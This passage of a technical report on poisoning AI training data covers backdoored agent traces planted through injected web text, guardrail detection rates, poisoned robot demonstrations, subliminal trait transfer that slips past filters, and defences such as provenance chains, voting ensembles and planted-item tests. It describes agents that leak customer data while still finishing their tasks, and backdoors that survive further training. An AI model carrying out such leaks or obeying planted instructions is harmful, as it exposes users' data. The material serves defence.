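| The same, with Granite Guardian | 42.6% | 100% | 15.5% | 92.7% |

In these runs the trigger was the injected instruction itself, so the attacker has to show the finished agent the same text. The experiment therefore shows that contaminated traces make an agent much more likely to obey an injection it has seen before, but not that a website owner can plant a backdoor with a harmless-looking trigger. The direct attacks did use harmless-looking triggers, but in those the attacker edited the traces herself.

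### Why task success hides the fault

An agent can send a customer's address to a stranger and still complete the refund, so task completion rates can miss the poisoning. After fine-tuning on the contaminated customer-service traces, the student completed 43.8% of its tasks, compared with 41.7% for a student trained on clean traces, so the poisoning did not measurably reduce task completion. With direct poisoning at the same rate, the student completed 35.4%, which might be a real drop or chance. A developer with no clean version for comparison would see only an improvement on the original 22.6%.

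Collectors often keep only the traces in which the task succeeded, as Boisvert and colleagues did for customer service. This filter removes attacks that derail the task, but not those that leak data and then let the agent complete it. When the researchers instead made the backdoor send the agent to the attacker's website, the attack worked 69% of the time, but the agent completed only 5% of its tasks, which any developer would notice.

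Later reinforcement learning didn't stop the attack either. The researchers trained a poisoned customer-service agent on 200 clean tasks and rewarded it for completing them. After three passes, its task success had risen from 35.4% to 45.3%, but the attack success rate was still 99.6%. The trigger never appeared in those tasks, so there were no leaks for training to correct. Even if it had appeared, the agent would still have been rewarded whenever it leaked data and completed the task. Boisvert and colleagues suggest scoring each step instead of the result, but did not test this.

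Backdoors already present in a published model were just as persistent. After further training on up to 5,000 clean customer-service and general tool-use examples, the attack success rate stayed above 90%, and on the web it stayed at 100%. The test was severe because the researchers had planted these backdoors with poisoning rates of 50% and 25%.

### What screening caught

Before training, the researchers ran four guardrail models over the traces from the contaminated environments.

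| Guardrail model | Web: poisoned traces flagged | Web: clean traces flagged | Customer service: poisoned traces flagged | Customer service: clean traces flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.9% |
| AprielGuard | 69.3% | 0% | 9.7% | 6.5% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.4% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 6.6% | 6.0% | 20.8% | 50.3% |

Only AprielGuard's result on the web would be useful in practice. AprielGuard would still leave about 380 of the 1,242 poisoned traces (the paper gives 372). Boisvert and colleagues conclude that these would be more than enough to compromise a model, but their evidence doesn't fully support this. In the direct attack, 225 examples had only just begun to have an effect, and near-certain success required 454.

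GPT-OSS-Safeguard flagged half of the clean customer-service traces because they contain addresses and card numbers. The study counted a flag as correct only if it pointed to the right step, so a collector who discarded every flagged trace would remove more than 20.8% of the poisoned traces, but would also lose half of the clean ones.

The researchers tried a different kind of detector, Watch the Weights, on the models that started with a backdoor. It compares a model's parameters before and after fine-tuning, finds the main directions of change, and flags inputs that activate them unusually strongly. It caught every attack, but it also flagged 97% of harmless customer-service tasks and all harmless web tasks, which made its alarms useless to a developer. These false alarms occurred because the data used to set the detector's normal range differed too much from the agent's actual tasks.

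### Choosing a teacher that resists injected instructions

Environment poisoning works only when the teacher follows the planted instruction, and the teacher in the web experiment was Llama 3.1 70B, a model from 2024. Anthropic's July 2026 safety report on Claude Opus 5 includes tests of newer models. Professional testers wrote attacks for 129 browser tasks and made ten attempts at each. With the models set to reason before acting and no extra safeguards, the attacks succeeded in 31.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.8, 3.7% on Opus 5 and 0.93% on Sonnet 5.

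At those rates, an attacker who wants 200 poisoned traces would have to get her text in front of the teacher about 630, 5,400 or 21,500 times. She would probably need more attempts, because the testers refined their attacks on these same tasks. Models from the same company differ so much that a collector has to check the one she plans to use. On another set of attacks, the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was 2.0% for Opus 5, 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 43.9% for Luna, also from OpenAI. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that comparison.

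Even a resistant teacher can be unsafe to learn from. *On-policy distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel* (2026) points out that developers can rarely verify whether a third-party teacher has a backdoor. A teacher may also pass on hidden traits through text that looks harmless.

### Controls on the recording environment

Boisvert and colleagues tested ways of finding contaminated traces, but not ways of keeping a recording environment clean. Most of the controls below are inferred from how the attack works. A few have been tested on agents in use, and those tests are relevant because a teacher collecting traces is also an agent in use.

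The collector can save a frozen copy of each site, inspect its pages once, and serve the same version to every demonstrator. The site's owner then can't alter a page after the inspection or show agents something that people don't see. The inspection has to cover the page's code as well as its appearance, because the planted text in the web experiment was invisible on screen.

Allow-lists restrict which sites an agent can open and which addresses can receive data. In the experiments, the stolen data went to a server unrelated to the task, so a list of permitted destinations would have stopped the transfer. The collector also has to discard any trace that contains a blocked attempt, because the attempt is still recorded and a student trained on the trace would learn to make it.

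Isolated accounts contain only an invented name, address and card number. This protects real people during recording and lets the collector check for problems by searching for the invented details. The address, for example, should appear only in requests to the shop.

Separating page content from instructions means marking everything from a page or tool as material the model should read but not obey. Anthropic adds two outside checks, one that inspects incoming text for hidden instructions and one that blocks dangerous outgoing actions. With both in place, none of the browser attacks on Opus 5 succeeded, and the success rate of attacks on Opus 4.8 fell from 31.5% to 0.08%. This is the best evidence for any control on the list, although nobody has measured how many poisoned traces this control would keep out of a dataset.

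All later checks depend on a complete log of what the agent received, including hidden page elements and raw tool output. Screenshots alone would not have shown the web attack.

With that log, a collector can replay a trace in a copy of the site without comments, advertisements or other third-party text. If an action disappears, the removed text probably caused it. *AgentDrift* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) describes a related method called MELON, which runs the agent again with the user's task hidden. If the agent makes the same tool calls, something on the page must have prompted them.

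The last control is to reject traces containing actions the task did not need. It works best if the collector lists the permitted tools before the agent opens any page, since planted text can't influence a list that already exists. For example, Pinjari and Saint-Germain had a language model write thousands of artificial traces, including some of agents under attack. Their banking agent had no tool for sending messages. When they asked for traces in which an attacker took over the agent completely, their checking program rejected 2,160 of 2,416, mostly because the agent tried to send or forward an email.

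Automated review is a poor substitute for such rules. A simple statistical detector found 88% of the artificial traces in which the attacker kept control to the end, but only 8.2% of those in which the agent took one or two harmful actions and then returned to its task. The customer-service agents in *Malice in Agentland* behaved in this second way. A language model reviewing the traces flagged 1,494 of the 1,500 that were harmless but looked suspicious.

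| Control | What it can still miss | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen copies | Text planted before the copy | Inference |
| Allow-lists | Comments on permitted sites; leaks through permitted services | Inference |
| Isolated accounts | Attacks that don't involve the account's data | Inference |
| Separating content from instructions | New kinds of injection | Tested on agents in use |
| Complete logs | Nothing by themselves; someone has to examine them | Inference |
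| Replay | Planted text that is in both copies | Related method for agents in use |
| Rejecting unneeded actions | A needed action with a false detail, such as the wrong recipient | Similar limits for agents in use; artificial traces |

### Poisoned robot demonstrations

Robots also learn from demonstrations, in which the observations are camera images and joint positions and the actions are movements. Very few poisoned recordings can be enough to compromise a robot. Bühler and Schutera (2026), in *!Imperio, smolVLA*, trained a low-cost robot arm on 320 recordings of someone placing a Lego brick on a black square. They added one or three poisoned recordings in which the written instruction contained a trigger word and the arm held a fixed position. Without the trigger, the robot succeeded about half the time, whether or not its training data was poisoned. Adding the unfamiliar trigger word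 to the instruction reduced the success rate to 27.8% even without poisoning. With the trigger, one poisoned recording reduced the rate to 6.7%, and three reduced it to zero.

An ordinary object can serve as the trigger. In *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) altered five recordings, a tenth of the total, so that two industrial arms would mishandle a part whenever a common workshop object lay at the edge of the scene. The attack worked in eight to ten of ten runs with the object present, and the arms did their jobs equally often without it. A safety system that monitors only speed and force would not react to a dropped part, because dropping it breaks neither limit. After further training on clean recordings, the attack still worked in three or four of five runs. Covering suspicious parts of the background before the image reached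 the model restored the task in all five, although the paper also reports one successful attack under this defence.

Making a robot carry out an entirely different task is harder. In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) did so in 78% of simulated trials on average by poisoning five of 500 recordings, but their attacker also controlled how the model was trained. Someone who only contributes recordings can only mix poisoned recordings with clean ones, and two earlier methods that do this succeeded 13% and 16% of the time with the same amount of poison.

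The hardest attack to screen for leaves every recorded action correct. *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* (Kalra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) describes such an attack on a model that learned to drive a simulated racing car from recordings. The researchers added a tiny red square to 5% of the images in which the driver was accelerating, or 2.3% of all images, and changed none of the actions. The trained model accelerated in 96% of images containing the square, compared with 31% for an unpoisoned model. The poisoning hardly changed the model's ordinary driving score.

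An attacker could teach a robot to associate an object with a movement by putting the object in view only during that movement. A website owner might similarly poison recordings of people using the site by hiding a phrase only on pages where nearly everyone clicks "accept". Both attacks are inferences from the driving experiment. Collectors can make them harder by moving background objects at random between recordings, so that no object consistently appears with a particular action.

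### Supervised stations and home recording

At a supervised recording station, the collector sets up the cameras, background and software, and someone can watch the demonstrator. In a home, the contributor controls all of this. She can also choose the robot's initial state, which *State Backdoor* (2026) treats as a natural place to attack. At a station, the collector can reset the arm to positions of their own choosing.

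Remote logs may also be false. *Seeing is Not Believing* (2026) describes how a compromised software package could make a robot do one thing while sending camera images and joint readings that show it doing another. The attack depends on nobody having an independent sensor. A station can have a second camera connected to a separate computer, but a dishonest contributor at home could tamper with that setup too.

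Limits per person offer little protection for robot data. If three recordings do damage, the formula used earlier for contributors, with five identities per attacker and a safety margin of two, allows each person

3 / (5 × 2) = 0.3 recordings.

Somebody therefore has to watch the remote recordings, which can be feasible even for a large collection. Bühler and Schutera report that the community collection of LeRobot, an open robotics project, held 22,900 recordings with 10.6 million images. At an assumed 30 images a second, watching them all would take about 100 hours. A viewer would easily spot an arm that stays still for 15 seconds or drops a part, but not a trigger that accompanies correct movements.

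The evidence on where to record is thin. None of these studies compares data from stations with data from homes, so the argument for supervision rests on what it lets the collector control. None reports an attack outside an experiment. Bühler and Schutera tested only one task, one robot and one trigger word, and they don't know whether three poisoned recordings would still be enough in a much larger collection.

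### What a closed setting leaves out

A controlled collection environment also removes much of what an agent will meet in use, such as unfamiliar layouts, expired logins and badly lit kitchens. Models that imitate demonstrations handle unfamiliar situations poorly, and one mistake tends to lead to a situation even further from anything in the recordings. Suppose any mistake ruins a task of 40 steps. An agent that errs on 1% of steps completes

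0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 67%

of its tasks. If unfamiliar pages raise the error rate to 3%, it completes only 30%.

Clean recordings give the agent no practice in resisting hostile text. But deleting every instruction from the pages would be a mistake. Pinjari and Saint-Germain cite a finding that most third-party instructions are harmless and useful, like a note on how to enter a date.

*RAISED* (2026) starts from clean recorded traces that have passed a check, then inserts hostile instructions into the tool outputs and leaves the rest unchanged. The training target remains what the model would have done on the clean version, so the student sees attacks during training but learns actions that the attacker did not influence. The training set had 10,000 such traces, with an injection ratio of 0.5.

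Another mixed scheme is to record most traces on frozen copies and a smaller number on the live web, with a full replay of every live one. The collector can also limit how many traces include content from any one site. In the customer-service experiment, 80 poisoned traces were the fewest with any effect. If an attacker might own five sites, the same formula and safety margin give

80 / (5 × 2) = 8 traces per site.

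For robots, the collector can vary the lighting, objects and furniture at a station, and use home recordings to test the robot rather than train it. If the robot's predicted movements are wrong in a certain kind of kitchen, the collector can rebuild that kitchen at the station and record new demonstrations there.

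## Screening data, recording provenance and limiting what remains

Some poisoned data will get past every control on contributors, tasks and recording equipment. Before training, a collector can still look for it and keep records that make it easier to remove later. The training method can also limit how much a few bad items change the model. Filters and inspectors are good at spotting wrong labels and strange strings, but in several experiments they missed most of the poison that looked like ordinary data.

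### The order of the steps

Cheap checks should come before expensive ones, and nothing should reach training until all of them are finished.

1. Quarantine new data in a separate store that training programs cannot read, and compute a hash of each item on arrival. A delay of a few weeks gives other checks time to expose a bad account. It also stops an attacker from watching the model react and adjusting her next submission.
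2. Remove duplicates, so that one poisoned document can't enter 250 times. Hashes find exact copies, and shared runs of words find near copies. Record which accounts sent them, since that may expose a Sybil attack. Matching votes from different raters are not duplicates and should stay.
3. Apply fixed rules, for example against hidden characters, impossibly fast work and contributions above the personal limit.
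4. Have a language model screen what is left for things that rules can't judge, such as a polite insult or dangerous advice.
5. Compare the data with a trusted reference set to find words, subjects or opinions that are unexpectedly common.
6. Have people inspect a random sample, including some items that the filters rejected. Otherwise nobody will notice if a filter is discarding a dialect or an honest minority opinion.
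7. Sign the accepted dataset, store a copy that nobody can edit, and train only on that copy.

### What a random sample can find

Suppose a dataset contains m poisoned items. Inspectors look at a random share s of the data and recognise a poisoned item with probability q. Their chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − s·q)ᵐ.

The simple backdoor described earlier needs only 250 poisoned items. If inspectors check 1% of a dataset containing that many, and recognise every poisoned item in the sample, they have a 92% chance of finding at least one. If they recognise only one in ten, the chance drops to 22%.

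Recognition is the harder term to improve, because money can raise s but not q. Inspecting 10% of the data would restore the 92%, but at ten times the cost and only if inspectors miss each poisoned item independently of the others. If all the poisoned items share one disguise, an inspector who misses the first will probably miss the rest. Suppose the inspectors have only a 10% chance of seeing through the disguise at all. Their chance of finding any poisoned items in a 1% sample is then 0.1 × 92% ≈ 9%, and reading the entire dataset would raise it only to 10%.

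Some poisoned data can't be recognised from any single item. *PoisonForge* (2026), a benchmark for poisoned instruction data, describes trigger-free examples that make a model insert content the attacker chose whenever it does a certain task. For example, an attacker might submit many travel answers that recommend the same hotel chain. Each recommendation is normal, and only the repetition is suspicious.

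It is therefore tempting to show inspectors all of one person's work at once. But this makes the sample less likely to include the attacker. If she spread 250 documents over ten accounts, reading everything from a random 1% of accounts would include one of hers only

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 10%

of the time. A better plan is to read single items chosen at random, and to call up everything else from the same account whenever one looks odd.

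Finding one poisoned item also leaves nearly all the others in place. An inspector who reads 1% of the data and recognizes every poisoned item in it finds, on average, two or three of the 250. After finding one, the collector should therefore hold the whole batch while tracing the rest.

### What inspectors and programs recognise

In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) tested how well people recognise poisoned images. They made 16 sets of 1,000 small images and poisoned 100 images in each, using a different attack for each set. They recruited 48 inspectors from three data-labelling companies, and three inspectors checked each set.

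| What the attacker changed | Attacks tested | Poisoned images the inspectors missed |
|---|---|---|
| Only the label | 1 | 8.3% |
| The label and the picture | 10 | 10.8% |
| Only the picture | 5 | over 86% |

When the labels were correct, inspectors did little better than chance, since flagging a tenth of the images at random would miss 90% of the poison. They also flagged 9.13% of the clean images. If inspectors checked a 1% sample at these rates, from a dataset of 100,000 items with 250 poisoned ones, they would flag about 91 clean items and probably none of the two or three poisoned ones.

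The good result for wrong labels comes from only three people. It may also not carry over to ratings, because anyone can see that a picture of a frog labelled "truck" is wrong, but careful raters often disagree about which of two answers is better.

Zeng and colleagues also tried five automated methods for picking out images that were probably clean. Each did worse than random choice against at least one of four attacks. In one case, a method picked only poisoned images from the class under attack, where random choice would have picked 90% clean ones. The method selected the images that a trained model rated most typical of the class. The attack had altered its images so that a model would rate them as especially typical, which probably explains the result.

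### Trusted reference sets

Many automated defences compare new data with a reference set assumed to be clean, and some fail if even a little of that set is poisoned. Zeng and colleagues tested a program that detected 99.95% of poisoned images using 100 clean ones. When one of those 100 was poisoned, it detected 3.11%. Collectors should therefore commission the reference set from people they trust, because neither inspectors nor programs can reliably select a clean set from suspect data.

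Zeng and colleagues developed an automated way to choose a clean subset for collectors who have no trusted source. It divides the data so that a model trained on one part makes the largest possible errors on the other, on the theory that a model trained on clean data will do badly on poisoned data. In their tests, the subsets it picked contained no poison. But picking 1,000 safe images is much easier than finding every poisoned one. In *SAGE*, Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) used the same method as a filter, and discarding the 1,000 lowest-ranked images removed at most 21% of the poison.

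Han and colleagues' own method uses a reference set of only 22 images. Twenty are clean, two from each of ten classes, and two are known to be poisoned. A program scores how similar each new image is to every reference image and calculates a weighted vote,

p = (sum of e^(τ × similarity) over poisoned references) / (the same sum over all references),

where τ sets how much close matches count. It removes the new image if p is at least 0.5. With τ = 10, an image with a similarity of 0.9 to both poisoned references and 0.5 to all the clean ones gets p = 0.85. Two close matches outweigh twenty distant ones.

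The method found on average at least 480 of 500 poisoned images in a set of 50,000 when the attacks used no trigger. It discarded up to 2% of the data, and between a third and a half of the discarded images were clean. It found only about half the poison in a dataset with 200 classes. It was also weaker against backdoors, whose success rates fell from about 90% or more to between 13% and 46%. It discarded several times as many clean images when the clean references did not cover every class evenly. A reference set for text should likewise include every language, dialect and type of task in the collection.

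The method needs two confirmed examples of the attack to start, so it is better suited to cleaning up after a known attack than to detecting a new one. Han and colleagues tested it only on images.

### Poison that survives every content filter

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues discovered subliminal learning, the effect behind the German number lists described earlier. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) gives the example of a teacher model that favors owls. A student that starts from the same base model and learns from number sequences the teacher generated names owls when asked about animals. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found the same effect in models that also process images, where it grew with the amount of data from the teacher.

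Cloud and colleagues proved that one sufficiently small training step on any output of such a teacher moves the student's parameters towards the teacher's, as Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) report in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*. A simplified calculation shows why the subject of the data doesn't matter. Suppose the teacher's parameters differ from the base model's by a small amount Δ. On any set of prompts, its outputs then differ by about JΔ, where J describes how those outputs respond to small changes in the parameters. If training reduces the squared difference between the two models' outputs, one step changes the student's parameters in proportion to JᵀJΔ. The part of that change that points towards the teacher is proportional to

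Δ · (JᵀJΔ) = |JΔ|²,

which is never negative, whatever the prompts are about. The argument fails if the student starts from different parameters, and in experiments the effect then almost vanished.

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) removed that restriction. They told a teacher model to love a target, such as the United Kingdom, and to answer everyday requests briefly. They then discarded every answer that matched any of about 100 word patterns or in which another model detected any liking for the target. The remaining data seemed to teach only brevity, with one answer defining an API as "A software intermediary."

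The researchers used up to 52,000 of these examples to fine-tune models, including some from other companies. They then tried to clean the data with 11 defences, including a control that deleted a random tenth of it. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 named the target when asked for its favourite religion, country and so on. Models trained on clean data almost never named it. The judge was a language model that knew the target and how the attack worked.

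| Target | Poison flagged by the judge | Named after random deletion | Named after the judge's filtering | Named after paraphrasing every answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 1.4% | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| Ronald Reagan | 2.3% | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| Stalin | 2.8% | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| United Kingdom | 5.8% | 50% | 56% | 44% |

Neither the judge nor a filter based on word counts flagged more than 6% of the poison, which is about how often such filters flag clean data. Both work on cruder attacks and caught every poisoned example in a dataset that relied on an inserted nonsense word.

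Draganov and colleagues call the effect of judging and paraphrasing marginal, but this understates the effect of paraphrasing. In the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, paraphrasing cut the share of answers naming Reagan from 78% to 24%, although the share naming the United Kingdom rose from 36% to 52%. A classifier trained on real examples of the poison stopped the Stalin attack but not the other three. The researchers did not test whether human inspectors could see a pattern.

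The attack worked best with open-ended requests such as "tell me a story". With 5,000 of these, a model named the target more than half the time, compared with less than 20% for moderately open ones. Open requests presumably leave the teacher more room for subtle choices of wording. Larger models were also more susceptible. In a test with 30 public figures, the poison benefited more of them in a model with 27 billion parameters than in smaller models of the same family.

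The share of poisoned examples mattered more than their number, unlike in the backdoor experiments of Souly and colleagues. Poisoning 2,000 of 5,000 examples had about the same effect as poisoning 4,000 of 10,000. In the main experiments every example was poisoned, and in a version with a trigger 25,000 of 50,000 were. A person who supplies one example in a thousand is therefore unlikely to succeed this way. The realistic dangers are a vendor who supplies most of a dataset and a chatbot that most contributors secretly use.

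Draganov and colleagues recommend combining provenance records with checks on the dataset as a whole and audits of the finished model. If poisoning can't be detected from an answer's content, the most useful fact about the answer may be which person or model produced it.

Provenance also makes another defence possible. Egan and colleagues fine-tune copies of one base model on several datasets from the same teacher and compare the resulting changes in the parameters. A hidden trait should appear almost equally in every copy, while skills should vary with the task. The method divides the average change in each direction by its variance, which, in simplified form, works like this:

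- The trait has an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1, so it scores 1/0.01 = 100.
- A skill has an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, so it scores 5/4 = 1.25.

The trait stands out even though it is five times smaller. In experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model, the calculation revealed hidden animal preferences without anyone specifying what to look for, and the researchers could suppress them with almost no loss of skill. The calculation always produces a direction, even when there is no trait, so someone has to amplify that direction in the model and see what changes. The collector also has to know which datasets came from the same teacher.

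A simpler option is to penalise the student for drifting from the base model early in training. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that this reduced hidden traits more than paraphrasing, but a stronger penalty also made the student learn less of the intended task.

### What a provenance record can prove

Besides the account, the time, the version of the task and any later changes, a useful provenance record holds:

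- the supplier, and who wrote the prompt
- any software or language model used, with its version and its own instructions
- the old text, the reason and the editor for each change
- the results of each check, and the training runs that used the item

The record is worth little if the attacker can edit it. An employee who flips a label in a preference database could also change the entry that names the rater. Hashes make such changes visible. The system computes the hash of each record together with the hash of the one before it:

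h₁ = hash(record 1), h₂ = hash(record 2, h₁), h₃ = hash(record 3, h₂).

Changing record 1 changes h₁, and therefore h₂ and h₃. An editor with full access could recompute them all, so the collector also needs a digital signature. A program signs the latest hash with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The people who edit data must not have the secret key. A copy of each day's signed hash should go to someone outside the team, because otherwise an insider could delete the newest records and present an older signed version as the current one.

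These measures make the record tamper-evident, meaning that they reveal changes but don't prevent them. Restoring the original requires a backup. The collector can keep personal details and the contributions themselves outside the chain and store only their hashes in it, so that it can still delete a person's data on request.

A valid signature proves that someone with the right key signed exactly these data, but not that the data are true or that the signer was the key's owner. A verified contributor can lie about vaccines, or declare that she wrote a text herself when she pasted it from a chatbot, and the record will show nothing wrong. Once there is other evidence against a contributor, investigators can use the record to find every model trained on her work.

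### Separate models that vote

Training can also limit the damage even if no one finds the poison. In partition aggregation, the developer divides the data into slices that don't overlap, trains a separate model on each, and has the models vote on every answer. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) assign each item to a slice by a fixed rule that depends only on the item, so adding or deleting one item affects only one slice and at most one vote.

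Suppose 50 models vote 34 to 16 to refuse a request. Each model that an attacker turns takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other, so the lead of 18 shrinks by two. After eight such changes the vote is 26 to 24, after nine it is tied, and after ten the attacker wins. The refusal therefore survives poison in any eight slices, or nine if ties go to the original winner. In general, a result with V₁ votes for the winner and V₂ for the runner-up survives k corrupted slices if

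V₁ − V₂ ≥ 2k + 1.

The rule makes no assumption about the attack. It treats a single bad item as enough to control a slice completely.

Slicing by item offers no guarantee against someone with 250 documents, because the documents would end up in nearly all of the 50 slices. The collector can instead put everything a contributor submits into the same slice, so that each person can change only one vote, however many items she sends. The 34 to 16 vote would then survive eight malicious people. Levine and Feizi did not test this version, but their proof carries over if the assignment depends only on a verified identity. Without verification, an attacker with ten accounts could reach ten slices. If contributors in different slices copy from the same chatbot, the collector would have to slice by chatbot instead.

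The drawback is that each model learns from only a small part of the data, so it makes more mistakes, the votes are closer, and the guarantee weakens. Levine and Feizi could guarantee at least half of the answers against more than 500 added or deleted images for handwritten digits, but only nine for a harder set of photographs.

Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, extended the method to language models, which write one token at a time. Changing one token affects all those after it, so in the strictest version the models must vote on each token before any of them continues. The researchers also calculated how many poisoned examples an attacker would need to produce a particular harmful output, rather than any change at all.

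In their largest test, they divided 50,000 examples of an agent choosing software tools into 500 slices and fine-tuned one model on each. For the median request, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples to make the agent call a different tool. The maximum possible is 250, so the models' votes must have been nearly unanimous. Together, the models chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. But running all 500 one after another on a single processor raised the response time from 0.3 to 150 seconds. Running them in parallel would bring it back down but would need much more hardware. All 500 started from the same pretrained model, so they would all inherit any poison from pretraining.

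The guarantees were weaker for preference data split into 20 slices. With plain voting, changing nine comparisons provably could not alter the first token of the answer for 10% to 46% of prompts, depending on the model. Voting did better against an actual attack that poisoned 10% of the comparisons to promote or mention a chosen subject, such as a company. The attack's highest success rate fell from 48.9% to 5.7%. No guarantee covers an attack that large, but the separate models may have learned the attacker's content less consistently, so that it seldom won a vote.

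### Attackers who adapt during collection

Partition aggregation assumes a fixed dataset, but if a developer continuously updates a model from user feedback, an attacker can watch each update and choose her next rating accordingly. In *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025) calculate a limit on the harm she can do.

In their simplest example, the model is a single number θ that follows the average of the ratings z:

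new θ = (1 − η − ησ)θ + ηz.

The learning rate η sets the size of each step, and σ pulls θ back towards zero. In the long run, θ settles around the average rating divided by 1 + σ. Suppose honest ratings average 0, and an attacker supplies 5% of all ratings and always gives the maximum of 10. She moves θ to 0.5 if σ = 0, but only to 0.25 if σ = 1. The protection also suppresses honest opinion, because if honest ratings averaged 4 and nobody attacked, σ = 1 would leave θ at 2 instead of 4. An attacker who can see θ may do more harm by always pushing it further in whichever direction it has already drifted.

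The general limit covers any such strategy. For any function λ, the average harm cannot exceed the largest possible value of

harm(θ) + E[λ(new θ)] − λ(θ),

where E stands for the expected value after the next update. Over a long run, the rises and falls in λ cancel out, so including them doesn't change the average harm. The difficulty is to find a λ that makes the limit low enough to be useful. Bose and colleagues managed this only for estimating averages and for linear classifiers, which add up weighted features. They applied it to a simple reward model of this kind, with features from an existing language model that training did not change.

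The calculation assumes that poisoned ratings arrive with a fixed probability and stay within known bounds, and choosing good settings requires having similar datasets in advance. No comparable guarantee exists for updating a whole language model. Quarantine is cruder but works for any model. An attacker who has to wait months to see the effect of her ratings has few chances to adjust them.

### Discounting the most influential comparisons

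Yang and colleagues propose a defence for direct preference optimisation in the simplified setting they used to study attacks. For each comparison, the collector can calculate how much the features of the two answers differ, and so how much flipping the label could matter, without knowing which labels are false. Before training, the method removes the K comparisons with the largest differences, where K is the most flipped labels the collector expects. A softer version keeps these comparisons but gives them less weight.

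A small example shows the trade-off. Of 1,000 comparisons, an attacker may flip 50. The 50 most influential could each shift the total push on the model by 1.5 units on average, and the next most influential by 1. With ordinary training, the attacker can move the average push by up to

50 × 1.5 / 1,000 = 0.075.

After the collector removes the top 50, she can move it by at most

50 × 1 / 950 ≈ 0.053.

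But removing comparisons also changes what the model learns. The paper's general formula allows a further shift of up to 0.125 for this, which makes the total guarantee worse than that of ordinary training. Removal is worthwhile only if the removed comparisons would have taught the model much the same as the rest.

In experiments with 160,000 comparisons, the researchers flipped 30% of the labels and measured how far the resulting model differed from one trained on clean data. When the attacker flipped exactly the most influential comparisons, removing them cut the difference from 0.155 to 0.018. Removal helped much less against an attack aimed at a particular model behaviour. Adding it to a penalty for moving away from the starting model cut the difference from 0.130 to 0.118.

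The collector also has to guess K. If K is too low, the guarantee no longer applies, and if it is too high, the method throws away more honest ratings than necessary. At K = 30%, the method discards 48,000 of the 160,000 comparisons. In tests with fewer flipped labels, the lost data and the penalty could do more harm than the attack.

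## Testing a collection pipeline, meeting official guidance and recovering from an attack

A collector can test how well its filters, limits and reviews work by having an authorised team submit harmless marked items through the normal route, then counting how many each stage stops and how long that takes. This is a better measure than the number of attacks caught, which doesn't show how many got past.

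### Planting 200 test items

The planted items should look like an attack but do no damage if reviewers miss one. Testers might write travel answers recommending a hotel chain that doesn't exist, or rate the plainly worse of two harmless answers as better. The items can't carry a visible label, because reviewers would soon learn to spot it, so someone outside the data team keeps a private list of each item's text, account and submission number. The batch stays in quarantine until that person has removed any planted items still in it. The submission numbers are needed to find them all, because an editor may have reworded an item, and a search for its original text would miss it.

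A manager should approve the test in writing. No reviewer should lose pay for missing a planted item, because reviewers would then start rejecting anything unusual.

Suppose 200 planted items go through four stages, with these invented results:

| Stage | Items arriving | Items stopped | Share stopped | 95% interval | Median time to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 200 | 60 | 30% | 24–37% | 1 minute |
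| Language-model screen | 140 | 70 | 50% | 42–58% | 2 hours |
| Human reviewer | 70 | 42 | 60% | 48–71% | 3 days |
| Comparison with reference set | 28 | 8 | 29% | 15–47% | 12 days |

Twenty items, or 10%, reach the accepted dataset. Another 200 items of the same kind would give a slightly different figure, so the collector needs a range. A standard formula for a share p among n items is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

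where z = 1.96 gives a range that contains the true share in about 95% of such tests. For p = 0.1 and n = 200, it runs from 6.6% to 14.9%. An attacker who wants 250 documents in the dataset would then have to submit about 2,500, or somewhere between 1,700 and 3,800. If each verified person may submit only 25, she needs around 100 people.

The comparison with the reference set received only the 28 items that every earlier stage had missed, so its results don't show that it is the weakest stage. To compare the stages fairly, the collector can run each one on all 200 items in a separate copy of the pipeline. At least half of the items that the reference-set comparison caught took 12 days or more to detect, so a one-week quarantine would have released them before then.

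The formula treats the items as independent, which they seldom are. If the testers wrote ten designs and submitted 20 versions of each, a filter that recognises one version will probably recognise most of the others. The effective number of items is then

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where m is the number of versions per design and ρ measures how closely their fates agree, from 0 to 1. With m = 20 and ρ = 0.5, the 200 items carry about as much information as 19 independent ones, and the range widens to roughly 3% to 31%. Many different designs are therefore worth more than many copies.

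Even if none of 200 independent items gets through, the true share that would get through could still be as high as about 3/200, or 1.5%. A pipeline that rejected everything would also produce this result, so the testers should submit ordinary honest items too and count how many are rejected.

### Letting the testers adapt

A single round of testing shows how the pipeline copes with people who know nothing about it, but real attackers learn how it works. A long-serving contributor can infer the rules from her rejected submissions, and an employee may be able to read the filter's code. The simulated vote riggers described earlier, for example, got past a detector most of the time by mixing in ordinary votes.

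The testers should therefore see which items survived and try again. Suppose 15 of the 20 survivors were polite product recommendations. The testers write 200 more in that style, and 110 get through. The success rate is then 10% for a newcomer and 55% for someone who has studied the system, and the collector should plan around the higher figure.

After the collector fixes the weakness, a different team should run the next test, because a filter adjusted to catch the first team's recommendations may have learned only that team's writing style.

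### Forethought's three situations

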